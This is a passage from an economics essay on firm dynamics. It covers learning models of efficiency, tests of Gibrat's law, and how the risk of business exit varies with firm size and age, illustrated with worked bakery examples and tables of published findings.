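
*Selection and the Evolution of Industry* (Jovanovic, 1982) suggests that nobody knows in advance which firms are efficient. A woman who opens a bakery may know how efficient bakeries usually are, but not how efficient hers will be. Her costs in the first year depend partly on the bakery's lasting efficiency and partly on chance, such as a broken oven. At the end of the year she uses those costs to revise her estimate of its efficiency. If the estimate rises, she expands, because an efficient bakery can make more bread at a profit. If it falls, she cuts back, and if it falls far enough, she does better to sell the ovens and close.

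Suppose that lasting efficiency varies among new bakeries with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that each year's result equals the bakery's efficiency plus an error with a variance of 1. If both follow normal distributions, the best estimate after *n* years is

estimate = (sum of the *n* results) / (*n* + 1)

We divide by *n* + 1 because what the owner knew about bakeries in general counts as much as one year's result. A first result of 1.2 gives an estimate of 0.6, and a second result of 0.3 lowers it to 0.5. By the tenth year, a new result has a weight of only one eleventh.

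The yearly revision of the estimate has a standard deviation of

1 / √(*n*(*n* + 1))

which is 0.71 at the end of the first year and 0.10 at the end of the tenth. To turn this into growth, suppose that the logarithm of a bakery's size equals the owner's estimate and that she closes if the estimate drops below a fixed level. The table compares a small bakery, whose estimate was 0.5 above that level at the start of the year, with a larger one, whose estimate was 1.0 above it. All bakeries start with the same estimate, so the larger kind appears only from the second year.

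| Year | Standard deviation of the revision | Small bakeries that close | Growth of small bakeries that stay open | Larger bakeries that close | Growth of larger bakeries that stay open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 24% | 0.29 | | |
| 2 | 0.41 | 11% | 0.09 | 0.7% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 4% | 0.03 | 0.03% | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.3% | 0.00 | under 0.01% | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.10 | under 0.01% | 0.00 | under 0.01% | 0.00 |

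Growth varies most among young bakeries because their owners still have the most to learn. Large bakeries rarely close because their owners' estimates of efficiency are far above the exit level, and old ones rarely close because one bad year hardly changes the owner's estimate. Revisions average zero across all bakeries, but young and small survivors grow fastest because the bakeries with the worst news have closed. Being small does not itself help a bakery grow in this example.

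Jovanovic also used the theory to explain some more tentative findings. One is that in industries dominated by a few firms, the large firms tend to earn high profits but the small ones don't. High prices should raise the small firms' profits too, so this pattern suggests that the large firms earn more because they are efficient and have lower costs.

An owner with a low estimate of the firm's efficiency has more reason to carry on in the second year than in the tenth, because the next result could still change the estimate a lot, so few firms may close at first. Pakes and Ericson show in *Empirical Implications of Alternative Models of Firm Dynamics* (1989 working paper, revised version published in 1998) that learning alone doesn't guarantee that the hazard falls with age. Suppose one new firm in ten has a product that customers want, and such a firm has a 50% chance each year of winning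 a big order. Other firms never win one. After three years without an order, the chance that a firm has a good product has fallen from 10% to 1.4%. If owners give up once it is below 2%, no firm closes in the first two years, 91% close at the end of the third, and the rest never close.

Real hazards are much smoother than this, but the hazard of the Barclays start-ups did rise before it fell. Berman, Rebeyrol and Vicard (2014) found more direct evidence of learning among exporters. Younger exporters changed their beliefs about demand in a foreign market more than older ones did, and firms that left a market gradually lost what they had learned there.

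### When efficiency changes

In Jovanovic's model a firm's efficiency never changes. Hopenhayn (1992), in *Entry, Exit, and Firm Dynamics in Long Run Equilibrium*, assumed instead that owners know how efficient their firms are but that efficiency rises and falls by chance. A firm closes when its efficiency drops too low, and new firms open as long as they expect to recover the cost of entry. Large firms are again less likely to close, because their efficiency has further to fall before it reaches the exit level. But turnover never ends, whereas in Jovanovic's model it dies out as the surviving owners become sure of how efficient their firms are.

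The two models also differ on age. In the table, a small bakery has an 11% chance of closing in its second year and a 0.3% chance in its fifth, at the same size. In Hopenhayn's model, two firms of the same size are equally likely to close regardless of age. Arkolakis, Papageorgiou and Timoshenko (2018), in *Firm Learning and Growth*, point out that learning models predict slower growth in older firms than in younger firms of the same size, and that models based only on chance changes in efficiency have difficulty matching this pattern.

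Such models usually assume that chance changes follow a normal distribution. Jaimovich, Terry and Vincent (2023), in *The Empirical Distribution of Firm Dynamics and Its Macro Implications*, found that this distribution doesn't fit the extreme changes in a large, representative set of firms. Another limitation, according to *Systematic Differences and Random Rates*, is that Jovanovic and Hopenhayn assume that firms are too small to affect prices. Their models therefore can't explain shakeouts, in which the number of firms in a new industry first rises and then drops sharply.

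In a third model, published by Richard Ericson and Ariel Pakes in 1995, firms invest to become more efficient. A start-up has an idea that may earn nothing yet, and its owner pays to develop it. Success raises the firm's efficiency, while progress by its rivals lowers it. The owner stops investing if the firm falls so far behind that catching up isn't worth the cost, or gets so far ahead that further improvement would add little to its value. Because this limits how far ahead a firm can get, a long enough run of bad luck will eventually close every firm, as with Dutta and Radner's profit-maximizer.

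### Shops and factories

To find out which kind of model fits real firms, Pakes and Ericson looked at how long a firm's early results remain informative. Exit rates among firms of the same age could not settle the question, because all these models predict that larger firms close less often.

If efficiency never changes, we can learn as much about a firm from its first year as from its latest. Suppose two shops both had a result of 1 last year, but their first-year results were 2 and 0. Using only these two years, we would estimate their efficiency at (2 + 1)/3 = 1 and (0 + 1)/3 = 0.33, whether the first year was two years ago or twenty. If firms can change their efficiency, the first year gradually becomes irrelevant.

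Pakes and Ericson used unemployment insurance records from Wisconsin for 1978 to 1986, which let them tell a closure from a change of owner. They grouped firms by their number of employees in recent years and checked whether, within a group, firms that had started larger went on to be larger. Among retailers that opened in 1979, starting size helped to predict size at age eight, even for shops that had been in the same size class in each of the previous four years. Among manufacturers, starting size made no detectable difference once Pakes and Ericson took account of size in the previous year alone.

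The two sectors also grew differently.

| Firms that opened in 1979 | Retail | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the first year | 1,180 | 327 |
| Firms in the eighth year | 464 | 154 |
| Average employees in the first year | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Average employees in the eighth year | 8.8 | 13.3 |
| Share with over 50 employees in the eighth year | 3.2% | 6.5% |
| Share with over 50 employees among all firms in the sector in 1978 | 3.3% | 19.6% |

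After eight years, large shops made up about the same share of the group as of retail as a whole, which suggests that most owners had found out what their shops could do. Large firms were still a much smaller share of the manufacturers in the group than of manufacturing as a whole. Pakes and Ericson conclude that Jovanovic's model fits retail and the model with investment fits manufacturing. This seems plausible, since a shopkeeper mostly discovers whether the neighbourhood wants what she sells, while a manufacturer can develop a better product.

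The evidence comes from one state and a few hundred firms, though, and the test depends on how owners choose the size of their firms. Pakes and Ericson assume that size follows the current year's result. In the bakery example, size follows the owner's estimate, which already includes every earlier result. Once last year's size is known, the first year's size would not help predict this year's, even if efficiency never changed. So the manufacturing result is weaker evidence against Jovanovic than it looks. The retail result is evidence of lasting differences between shops, but these could as easily be in location or the owner's ambition as in efficiency.

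Coad and colleagues found that growing start-ups outlast shrinking ones of the same size, which is also hard to reconcile with these models. If size follows the owner's estimate, two firms of the same age and size should be equally likely to survive. If it follows the current year's result, the firm that used to be larger should be more likely to survive, because it has the better record. The finding could fit the models if firms adjust their size slowly, so that a shrinking firm is still larger than its owner now thinks it should be.

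### Equally efficient firms with different amounts of money

A shortage of money can produce many of the same patterns among equally efficient firms. Suppose a bakery earns 20% a year on up to £100,000 of investment, and a bank will lend an owner only as much as she puts in herself, at 5% interest. An owner with £50,000 can open a £100,000 bakery and has no reason to expand. An owner with £10,000 can open only a £20,000 bakery. In the first year she earns £4,000, pays £500 in interest and reinvests the rest, so her capital grows by 35% a year until she catches up in the sixth year. Until then her bakery is smaller, younger and faster-growing, and a £10,000 loss in the first year would ruin her but not her richer rival.

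Thomas Cooley and Vincenzo Quadrini (2001) added costly finance to a model in which efficiency changes by chance. In their version, a firm's age and size each affect its growth and exit when the other is held constant. Gian Luca Clementi and Hopenhayn (2006) explained why lenders limit credit. The lender in their model can't see how much a business earns, so the borrower could hide money. The best contract starts with a small loan, increases it after good results and reduces it after bad ones, and enough bad results lead the lender to close the business. All the businesses in the model are equally good, so bad luck determines which ones close.

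Kueng, Yang and Hong (2014), in *Sources of Firm Life-Cycle Dynamics*, compared learning, finance and other theories with data on firms from across the Canadian economy, and found that current theories have both successes and shortcomings. They stress the need to separate the effects of age and size, because the theories often make similar predictions about one but different predictions about the other.

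### Does size protect a firm, or only reveal a good one?

Suppose 1,000 efficient firms each have a 2% chance of closing in a year, and 1,000 inefficient firms each have a 10% chance. Size has no effect on either chance, but 800 of the efficient firms are large and 800 of the inefficient ones are small. Of the 1,000 large firms, 36 close in a year (16 efficient and 20 inefficient). Of the 1,000 small firms, 84 close (4 efficient and 80 inefficient). Large firms are less than half as likely to close as small ones, but an inefficient small firm that borrows money and becomes large still has a 10% chance of closing, or more if it struggles to repay the loan.

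If the real economy worked like this, the survival of large firms would not be evidence for premise 3, that growth lowers the risk of exit. Evidence that growth is dangerous calls for similar caution. Zhou and van der Zwan point out in *Is there a risk of growing fast?* that small firms both grow faster and close more often, so the size classes with the fastest growth would have the most closures even if growth caused none of them.

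Growth-seeking could still indirectly help a firm survive where investment raises efficiency. In Ericson and Pakes's model, an owner who maximizes value stops investing once the firm is far enough ahead. A manager who kept investing because he wanted a bigger company would waste some of the owners' money, but he would also push the firm further from the level at which it would exit. If Pakes and Ericson are right about manufacturing and retail, this might work for a manufacturer but not for a shop.

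Size might also protect firms directly. Many industries have a minimum efficient scale, the smallest size at which a firm can produce as cheaply as possible, and a firm below it may have to grow to survive. Lotti, Santarelli and Vivarelli (1999), in *Does Gibrat's Law Hold in the Case of Young, Small Firms?*, think this is why small new manufacturers in some Italian industries grew fastest just after they opened.

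Comparing large and small firms with the same measured efficiency can fail to separate the two explanations if the measure is imperfect. Suppose a researcher's measure puts 80% of the firms in the example in the right group. Among the firms it rates as efficient, 2.5% of the large ones and 6% of the small ones close each year. Size still seems to protect firms, because a small firm rated as efficient is more likely to have been misclassified than a large one with the same rating.

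A better test would use firms that became larger for a reason unrelated to their efficiency. For example, a city might receive 200 equally good bids to supply its schools with bread and choose 100 winners by lottery, each of which has to double its staff. Fewer winners than losers should close in the following years if size itself protects firms, but the two groups should close at the same rate if hidden efficiency explains why large firms last. The contract would have to pay only enough to cover the cost of fulfilling it, because otherwise the winners might survive because of the extra money rather than their size.

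## Do small and young firms grow faster?

The theories in the last four sections disagree about which firms should grow fastest. If growth is mostly chance, size should make no difference. If owners gradually learn how efficient their firms are, young firms that survive should grow fastest. According to *The Size and Growth of Firms* (Singh and Whittington, 1975), managerial theories imply that large firms should grow faster, because most are run by salaried managers, who care more about growth than the owners who run most small firms. The answer matters for a growth-seeking organization because expansion might get harder as it grows.

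### Three tests of Gibrat's law

In 1962 the economist Edwin Mansfield pointed out that researchers could test Gibrat's law in three ways. The all-firms test includes every firm open at the start of a period and counts a closure as −100% growth. The survivors test includes only firms still open at the end. The large-firms test includes only survivors above their industry's minimum efficient scale.

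The following made-up figures show how the answers can differ.

| | Small firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Share that close during the year | 10% | 2% |
| Growth of the firms that stay open | 12% | 3% |
| Average growth, counting closures as −100% | 0.8% | 0.9% |

Under Gibrat's law, a firm's expected growth doesn't depend on its size. The law doesn't hold among surviving firms, because small survivors grow four times as fast as large ones. It roughly holds among all firms, because closures cancel out the small firms' faster growth. It also holds among large firms if those with 5,000 and 50,000 employees both grow by 3%.

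The all-firms average equals (1 + *g*)(1 − *h*) − 1, which is one less than the multiplier in the earlier formula for selection by expansion. So the all-firms test is the relevant one for determining which organizations end up with most of the economy's activity.

The answer also depends on whether researchers compare average growth or the whole distribution of growth rates. Under the strict form of the law, that distribution should be the same for firms of every size. In the example, average growth is almost equal, but the distributions differ because 10% of small firms and only 2% of large ones have a growth rate of −100%.

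This probably explains some of the conflicting results among the roughly 60 studies that Santarelli, Klomp and Thurik survey in *Gibrat's Law*. Mansfield compared the spread of growth rates among American steel, oil-refining and tyre firms in periods between 1916 and 1957. The law failed in seven of his ten samples when he counted all firms, and in four when he counted only survivors. Acs and Audretsch (1990) compared average growth rates, counting closures, in 408 American manufacturing industries from 1976 to 1980, and found no significant difference between size classes in 60% of them. Among 1,971 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 1995, small firms' higher failure rate offset their faster growth, much as in the example, and the same was true of young firms.

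### Studies of surviving firms

Most later research uses the survivors test, whose main weakness is survivorship bias. Researchers usually correct for this by estimating how a firm's chance of survival depends on its size, and then how much the missing firms distort average growth among the survivors.

Bronwyn Hall (1987) made this correction for 1,778 American manufacturers over 1972–79 and 1976–83. Smaller firms still grew faster, even though all the firms were already established. David Evans (1987) studied 42,339 firms in 100 American manufacturing industries between 1976 and 1980. Larger firms grew more slowly in 89% of the industries, and older firms did in 76%.

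Timothy Dunne, Mark Roberts and Larry Samuelson (1989) used five American censuses to study 219,754 manufacturing plants. Growth fell with size among plants of the same age, and with age among plants of the same size. These results are for plants, not firms. Acs and Armington (2001) studied about 6 million American establishments in 1994–95 and found that growth fell with the size of the establishment but not with the size of the firm that owned it. A small shop in a large chain grew about as fast as an independent shop of the same size and age.

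Size can have a large effect on growth just after a firm opens. In a study of new Italian manufacturers, Lotti and colleagues estimated that a rubber and plastics firm that started at half the size of another grew by about a quarter more in its first year. By the second year the difference was no longer statistically significant. Some of the first-year gap may come from firms that had not finished hiring when the records began. Among the 81 new food firms, size made no significant difference in any year. Seventeen of these were bakeries, which serve a neighbourhood and can be efficient while tiny. In Portugal, by contrast, José Mata followed 3,308 manufacturers that opened in 1983 and found that the smaller ones kept growing faster for the next four years.

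Three influential surveys in the 1990s, by Paul Geroski, John Sutton and Richard Caves, concluded that the evidence was against Gibrat's law. Sutton found that growth among surviving firms falls with size, but thought the law held when tested only on large firms. Geroski agreed that the growth of well-established corporations is roughly random. Audretsch, Klomp and colleagues object in *Gibrat's Law* that nearly all the evidence in these surveys comes from manufacturing, which employs less than a fifth of workers in OECD countries. Even in manufacturing, they count only three studies that clearly support the law among large firms.

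### Start-ups and regression to the mean

Most of these researchers had little or no data on firms' ages. Haltiwanger and colleagues had this data for nearly every private employer in the United States outside farming. They compared job growth in eight size classes between 1992 and 2005, using more than 70 million yearly observations of firms. When they sorted firms by starting size and ignored age, firms with one to four employees grew 15.2 percentage points a year faster than firms with 500 or more. The advantage was 3.3 points for firms with five to nine employees and 1.7 points for those with ten to 19.

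Start-ups account for much of this gap. Suppose that small bakeries have 100 employees in total at the start of a year. By the end, those bakeries have 95 employees, and new small bakeries have opened with 15. Employment at small bakeries as a group has grown by 10%, although it fell by 5% at the ones that already existed. The openings would not make an existing bakery likely to grow faster.

Regression to the mean accounts for much of the rest. The table shows what Haltiwanger and colleagues found when they dealt with each problem.

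| Comparison | Firms sorted by starting size | Firms sorted by average of starting and final size |
|---|---|---|
| All firms, ignoring age | The smallest grow much faster | Small firms grow somewhat faster |
| All firms, adjusting for age | The smallest grow fastest, but those with 5–499 employees grow more slowly than the largest | Larger firms grow faster |
| Continuing firms only | Small firms grow faster | Larger firms grow faster |

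Among continuing firms, adjusting for age made little difference, and whether small or large firms appeared to grow faster depended on how they were sorted by size. Neither sorting method is perfect, and the Greek data showed that the measure of size also matters, so the safest conclusion is that size has no consistent effect on growth. Using establishment age instead of firm age gave different results, because large, old firms own many small, new establishments.

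### Up or out

Among American firms that stayed open, those under five years old grew fastest, whatever their size, but young firms also closed far more often. Haltiwanger and colleagues call this pattern "up or out" and found it in every broad industry they examined.

Closures eliminated about 47% of start-ups' jobs within five years, although the figure in the paper's conclusion is about 40%. At the higher figure, the surviving firms would have to grow by 89% in five years, or 13.5% a year, to keep the group's total employment steady.

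In 2005 start-ups created about 3.5 million jobs, while the whole private sector gained 2.5 million. Young firms past the start-up stage lost jobs on balance, as did every other age group except the oldest. Over the whole period, excluding start-ups, a firm's age was only weakly related to its growth once closures are counted. Young firms that survived tended to grow fast, but because many closed, their average growth was not much higher than that of old firms.

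Old firms still create many new jobs because they employ so many people. Firms over ten years old with more than 500 employees held about 45% of American private-sector jobs and created almost 40% of new ones. Start-ups held about 3% of jobs but created almost 20% of new ones.

### Where Gibrat's law nearly holds

Gibrat's law fits large firms best. Santarelli and colleagues review a study of Italian firms from 1985 to 1990 that rejected the law overall but accepted it for firms with more than 45 employees. *From Gibrat's legacy to Gibrat's fallacy* (Cefis, Ciccarelli and Orsenigo, 2002) rejected the law on average but found that initially larger firms did not grow more slowly. It also found lasting differences in growth between individual firms, which supports premise 1.

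Among companies listed on the British stock market, the law failed in the opposite direction, with larger companies growing faster. Singh and Whittington studied 1,955 companies that survived from 1948 to 1960. Those with net assets under £250,000 grew by an average of 6.1% a year, and those with over £4 million grew by 8.4%. The relationship was weak, but it appeared in most industries. Managers' desire for growth could explain it, as could acquisitions, since buying another company adds to net assets and the buyers in Singh's takeover studies were usually much larger than the companies they bought.

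Small service businesses are a different case. Audretsch and colleagues studied 1,170 Dutch hospitality firms (restaurants, cafés, hotels, camping sites and the like) from 1987 to 1991. They compared the spread of growth rates in five parts of the industry. The law failed in four parts when they tested all firms, in two when they tested only survivors, and in one when they tested only large firms. The large-firm result is weak evidence, because three of the four passes used samples of only 23 to 34 firms.

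Their year-by-year estimates for survivors are more convincing. Growth was consistent with the law in 11 of 15 cases, and in the industry as a whole, doubling a firm's size changed its expected growth by no more than about 0.3 percentage points a year. Audretsch and colleagues argue that a family café needs little capital and can be efficient while small, so it does not need to grow quickly to survive. They cite a British study in which smaller firms did grow faster in distribution and hotels, where chains are more common.

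Lotti, Santarelli and Vivarelli (2007) suggest in *Defending Gibrat's Law as a long-run regularity* that competition produces firms that obey the law. They followed all 3,285 Italian firms that had employees and made radio, television and communication equipment in January 1987. By 1994 only 1,933 were still open. Over the whole period, a firm twice as large as another grew about 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly. Small firms also grew faster when closures were counted as −100% growth. The table gives the yearly estimates for surviving firms.

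| Year | Firms at the start | Reduction in growth if size doubles (percentage points) | Same, adjusting for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–88 | 3,285 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 1988–89 | 3,216 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 1989–90 | 2,893 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 1990–91 | 2,743 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 1991–92 | 2,564 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1992–93 | 2,347 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 1993–94 | 2,149 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In the last year of the study, the effect of size was no longer statistically significant. Lotti and colleagues conclude that the market had removed the less efficient firms and that the remaining core grew as Gibrat's law predicts.

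The table only partly supports this. The effect shrank in the early years, but age accounts for some of that. The last estimate is no smaller than the three before it, and it lost significance because the margin of error doubled, from about 0.7 to 1.5 points. Italy was also in recession in the early 1990s, which may have held back small, young firms in particular. An earlier Italian study found that younger firms grew faster during the expansion of 1983–86, but that age made hardly any difference in the recession of 1980–83.

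### How size and age affect continued growth

In this Italian industry, growth fell more with age than with size. Over the whole period, doubling a firm's size reduced its growth by about 1.1 percentage points a year at a given age, while doubling its age reduced growth by about 1.9 points at a given size. In the American data, age had a similar effect among survivors, but size had no consistent effect. The effect of age is therefore better established, although much of it disappears once we count closures.

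Old firms tend to grow more slowly because of what comes with age, not age itself. An old firm has usually reached an efficient size and served its most obvious customers, and its owner has little left to learn about how good the business is.

A firm can keep growing as it ages by opening new establishments. Haltiwanger and colleagues found that young firms mostly add jobs by expanding the establishments they have. Among firms of the same age, larger ones are more likely to open new establishments. This fits Acs and Armington's finding that growth falls with the size of the establishment, not of the firm. A bakery company with 500 shops may find it hard to double sales at each shop, but it can open another if it has spare managers and finds a town with enough demand.

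The example economy in the section on selection assumed that growth-seeking firms expand by 8% a year at any size and age. The assumption about size is plausible given the evidence on large firms, but the assumption about age is much more doubtful. If growth-seekers slow to 5% after ten years, while other firms still grow by 3% and the hazards stay the same, growth-seekers' share of activity rises from 50% to 54% in the first decade and then falls to 42% by year 50. Without the slowdown, it would rise to 69%. With a 6% hazard, growth-seekers would have to keep expanding by more than 6.3% a year to increase their share.

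## Do large and old firms fail less often?

Selection by expansion depends on survival as well as growth, so an organization whose growth slows with age can still gain ground if its risk of closing also falls. In official statistics, large and old firms close less often, but this would happen even if no firm ever became less likely to close.

### Exit rates by size and age

About 7.5% of American firms closed each year between 2015 and 2018, according to *Business Exit During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Crane, Decker and colleagues, 2022). The roughly 400,000 firms that closed each year employed only about 2% of workers, so the average closing firm was about a quarter the size of the average firm. Firms with fewer than five employees are the main reason the rate is so high.

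Age makes a large difference even among these tiny firms. More than 20% of new ones closed in a year, compared with well under 10% of those at least ten years old. That gap is much larger than the effect of the Great Recession, which raised the exit rate of all firms by about 1.5 percentage points.

*Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years* (Rim, 2025) gives survival figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which we can convert into average hazards. The hazards are approximate because the five-year figure is for businesses that opened in March 2019, while the others are for businesses that opened from 1994 onwards.

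| Age | Share still open at the end | Average hazard a year |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 years | 52% | 12% |
| Years 6–10 | 33% | 8% |
| Years 11–20 | 20% | 5% |
| Years 21–30 | 13% | 4% |

In these data, establishments are most likely to close in their first year. Of those that opened in March 2013, 20.4% closed within a year, and 34.7% were still open in 2023 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2024, *34.7 percent of business establishments born in 2013 were still operating*). Those that survived the first year closed at an average rate of about 9% a year over the next nine years.

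*The Effects of High Growth on New Business Survival* (Choi, Rupasingha and colleagues, 2017) uses a commercial database to follow 164,894 establishments that opened in the American state of Georgia in the 1990s, and finds a different pattern in the early years. Their hazard rose from 10.9% in the first year to 16.5% in the second, then fell to 5.1% by the ninth.

Andersen and Rozsypal found that smaller Danish firms do not become steadily safer with age either. Their exit rate starts to rise again when they are in their twenties and spikes in their late thirties. Owners' retirement is a likely reason, since someone who opens a business at 30 will be in their late sixties by then.

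### Separating size from age

Old firms tend to be larger than young ones, so a simple comparison can't show whether size or age matters. Many researchers separate the two with a proportional hazards model, which Taymaz, Güneş and Orhan (2006), in *Transferring the Risk of Failure*, for example, applied to Turkish manufacturers. In its simplest form,

hazard at age *t* = baseline hazard at age *t* × exp(*β* × ln(size))

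The baseline can rise or fall with age in any way. The researcher estimates *β* by comparing the size of each firm that closes with the sizes of the firms that were still open at the same age. If *β* were −0.3, a firm ten times as large as another would have half the other's hazard at every age.

Dunne, Roberts and Samuelson found in their American census data that the failure rates of manufacturing plants fell with both size and age. David Audretsch and Talat Mahmood (1995) followed more than 12,000 American manufacturing plants that opened in 1976, and found a lower risk of closing among those that started larger. José Mata and Pedro Portugal (1994) found the same among Portuguese manufacturers that opened in 1983. About a fifth of these firms closed within a year, and only half lasted four years. The risk was also lower for firms with several plants, and higher in industries that many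 other firms were entering.

Not every study finds that large and old firms fail less often. Taymaz and colleagues list three studies, one German and two Italian, in which a firm's starting size had no effect on its survival. In Georgia, establishments that opened with between 5 and 249 employees had similar exit rates, and exit rates rose among the largest and oldest establishments. Choi and colleagues suggest that companies with several plants sometimes close a large, inefficient one and move its staff elsewhere, in which case the company itself has not failed.

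The best-supported conclusion is that very small firms close more often than larger ones, and young firms more often than firms that have been open for ten years. Most studies find that age still matters among firms of the same size.

### Liabilities of newness and smallness

Sociologists who study organizations call a feature that raises the risk of exit a "liability". Arthur Stinchcombe introduced the liability of newness in 1965. The staff of a new bakery have to learn jobs that nobody there has done before and decide who does what, which leads to mistakes and quarrels. They have to trust colleagues and suppliers they have just met, and they have no regular customers, while an established bakery nearby may have served the same families for years. Stinchcombe thought these problems were worst for new kinds of organization, which can't hire people who have done the same job elsewhere.

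New organizations are usually small, so their high failure rate could be due to size alone. In 1983 John Freeman, Glenn Carroll and Michael Hannan tested this on American labour unions, semiconductor makers and newspaper publishers. Death rates fell with age in all three groups, even among organizations of the same size, though the pattern differed between closures and mergers. The researchers also found that being small and being large could each raise the risk of death.

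Howard Aldrich and Ellen Auster (1986) explained why being small is risky in itself. Small firms find it harder to raise money and to compete with large employers for staff, and tax rules can give their owners a reason to sell. Complying with regulation also costs them a larger share of their sales. If food safety paperwork costs £10,000 a year, that is 5% of sales for a bakery that sells £200,000 a year, but 0.1% for a company that sells £10 million.

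### The liability of adolescence

Josef Brüderl and Rudolf Schüssler (1990) found that West German businesses were relatively safe just after they opened, and that their risk of failure rose later as their starting money ran out. They called this the liability of adolescence. Owners also have little reason to close before finding out whether the business works.

Mark Fichman and Daniel Levinthal (1991) extended the idea from money to goodwill. A bank that has just approved a loan, or a customer who has just switched suppliers, wants to believe the decision was right and will overlook early mistakes. Fichman and Levinthal compared this early period to a honeymoon. A firm that starts with more money or goodwill should reach its riskiest age later, as in the gambler's ruin model.

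The Barclays start-ups and the Georgian establishments both had their highest hazard in the second year, as this theory predicts, but the official American data do not show the same peak. Part of the difference could come from how researchers date a closure. A bank account may stay open for months after a firm stops trading, so some first-year failures would count as second-year ones.

### How the hazard can fall when no firm becomes safer

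Stinchcombe's explanation implies that a firm becomes safer as its staff gain experience and its customers become loyal. But unobserved heterogeneity, meaning lasting, unrecorded differences between firms, can also make the observed failure rate fall with age.

Suppose 1,000 firms open in the same year. Half have a 20% chance of failing each year and half have a 5% chance, and these chances never change.

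| Year | Firms open at the start | Share with a 20% hazard | Hazard of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 875 | 46% | 11.9% |
| 5 | 612 | 33% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 382 | 18% | 7.6% |
| 20 | 196 | 4% | 5.6% |

The group's hazard falls by more than half, only because the weaker firms close first.

If each firm's hazard stays constant, the group's hazard falls every year by

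variance of the firms' hazards / (1 − average hazard)

In the first year of the example, the variance is 0.075², or 0.0056. Dividing it by 0.875 gives a fall of 0.6 percentage points. A variance can't be negative, so constant differences between firms can only make the group's hazard fall. If the group's hazard rises, as it does in the liability of adolescence, the risk must have increased for at least some firms, unless the closures were misdated.

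Researchers can test for hidden differences between firms if they find a good measure of a firm's quality when it opens. In a 2005 study of American iron and steel shipbuilders, Peter Thompson used firms' relevant experience before entering the industry as that measure. Before he accounted for this experience, survival depended on both age and size, as in most industries. Afterward, age and size made no difference, according to Taymaz and colleagues. This is strong evidence that a firm's quality can explain both patterns, though it comes from a single industry.

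### Rising risk among old firms

Some organizations become more likely to fail as they age. David Barron, Elizabeth West and Michael Hannan (1994) studied credit unions, which are member-owned savings and loan cooperatives, in New York City between 1914 and 1990. Small credit unions were more likely to fail than large ones, and among those of the same size, old ones were more likely to fail than young ones.

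This can be true even if old organizations are safer overall. Suppose the yearly hazard is 8% for small young credit unions, 12% for small old ones, 2% for large young ones and 3% for large old ones. If 20% of the young ones and 80% of the old ones are large, the average hazard is 6.8% for the young and 4.8% for the old. The old ones are safer on average because more of them are large, even though the hazard rises with age at any given size.

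An old organization that is still small may also be weaker than a young one of the same size, because it has had decades to grow and hasn't. The credit union result could therefore partly reflect which organizations stayed small rather than the effect of age.

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) describes two ways sociologists have suggested age could harm a firm. The first, the liability of senescence, is that a firm builds up rules and fixed relationships that make it slow and expensive to reorganize. The second, the liability of obsolescence, is that a firm gets better at what it does, but the market changes. A bakery might spend 30 years perfecting its deliveries to corner shops and then lose most of its customers when supermarkets open.

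### Selection for reliability

Hannan and Freeman argued in 1984 that selection may favour organizations that are slow to change. Customers, lenders and regulators prefer organizations that deliver consistent quality and can account for their spending. To do this, an organization needs routines that stay much the same from day to day, and those routines also make it hard to change. Hannan and Freeman called this resistance to change structural inertia, and expected it to increase with age and size.

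They also argued that a major reorganization brings back some of an old firm's liability of newness, because staff have to learn new jobs and customers have to learn what to expect. Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett (1993) found support for this among about 1,000 Finnish newspapers. Change raised a newspaper's risk of failure at first, but the extra risk faded over time. The disruption was worse for older newspapers.

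If Hannan and Freeman are right, seeking growth can make a firm more likely to fail. A bakery company that keeps entering new countries and taking over other kinds of business has to reorganize repeatedly, and may never become reliable. This weakens premise 3, that growth lowers the risk of exit or outweighs the added risk. But the argument applies mainly to growth that changes how a firm works. A company that opens the same shop in another town changes much less, so a chain of identical shops can grow fast while remaining inert.

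### Listed companies

Among listed companies, the risk of disappearing hardly depends on age. Daepp and colleagues followed more than 25,000 North American companies in the Compustat database between 1950 and 2009. The half-life of a company, the time in which half of a group disappears, was about ten years in every broad sector, which corresponds to a hazard of about 7% a year.

The estimated half-life depends on how researchers treat companies that were still open when the data ended. Leaving them out excludes the longest-lived companies and gives a half-life of seven years. Including them gives 10.5 to 11.9 years, depending on the method.

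These results are consistent with a liability of newness, because Daepp and colleagues counted a company's life from the first year it reported sales in the database. Most companies had already survived their riskiest years by then. Even so, fewer disappeared in the first few years than a constant hazard implies. Going public may protect companies for a while, as initial funding protects a new firm.

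Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of disappearances, while bankruptcy and liquidation together accounted for only 8%. Another 43% are recorded only as "other" or "unlisted". Since 7% of listed companies disappeared each year, a listed company's yearly risk of failure was between about 0.6% and 3.6%, depending on how many of the unexplained disappearances were failures.

The hazard is also only roughly constant. One of the curves Daepp and colleagues fitted flattens out, as if 7.5% of companies would never disappear. On that curve, the hazard falls from about 7% at the start to 5.5% after 20 years and 4% after 30.

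They also calculated that if every company had a constant hazard of 10% a year, about 4,500 out of 100 million would last a century and none would last two. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe are hundreds of years old, and the Japanese builder Kongo Gumi, founded in 578, lasted until 2006. Hidden differences in hazard between companies would easily explain this. If one company in 1,000 had a hazard of 1% a year, more than 13,000 of the 100 million would last 200 years.

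### What the link between size and survival leaves open

If size itself makes firms safer, selection by expansion favours growth-seeking firms more strongly. In the earlier example economy, growth-seeking firms had a constant hazard of 6% and the others 3%, and growth-seekers held 69% of activity after 50 years. Suppose instead that these are the hazards at the starting size, and that a tenfold increase in size halves a firm's hazard. Growth-seekers would then hold about 85% of activity after 50 years and make up 35% of the surviving firms instead of 17%.

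We cannot tell from the hazard studies which calculation is right, because efficiency could make a firm both larger and less likely to fail. Owners' expectations could also link size and survival, because an owner who thinks a business is likely to fail has good reason to keep it small.

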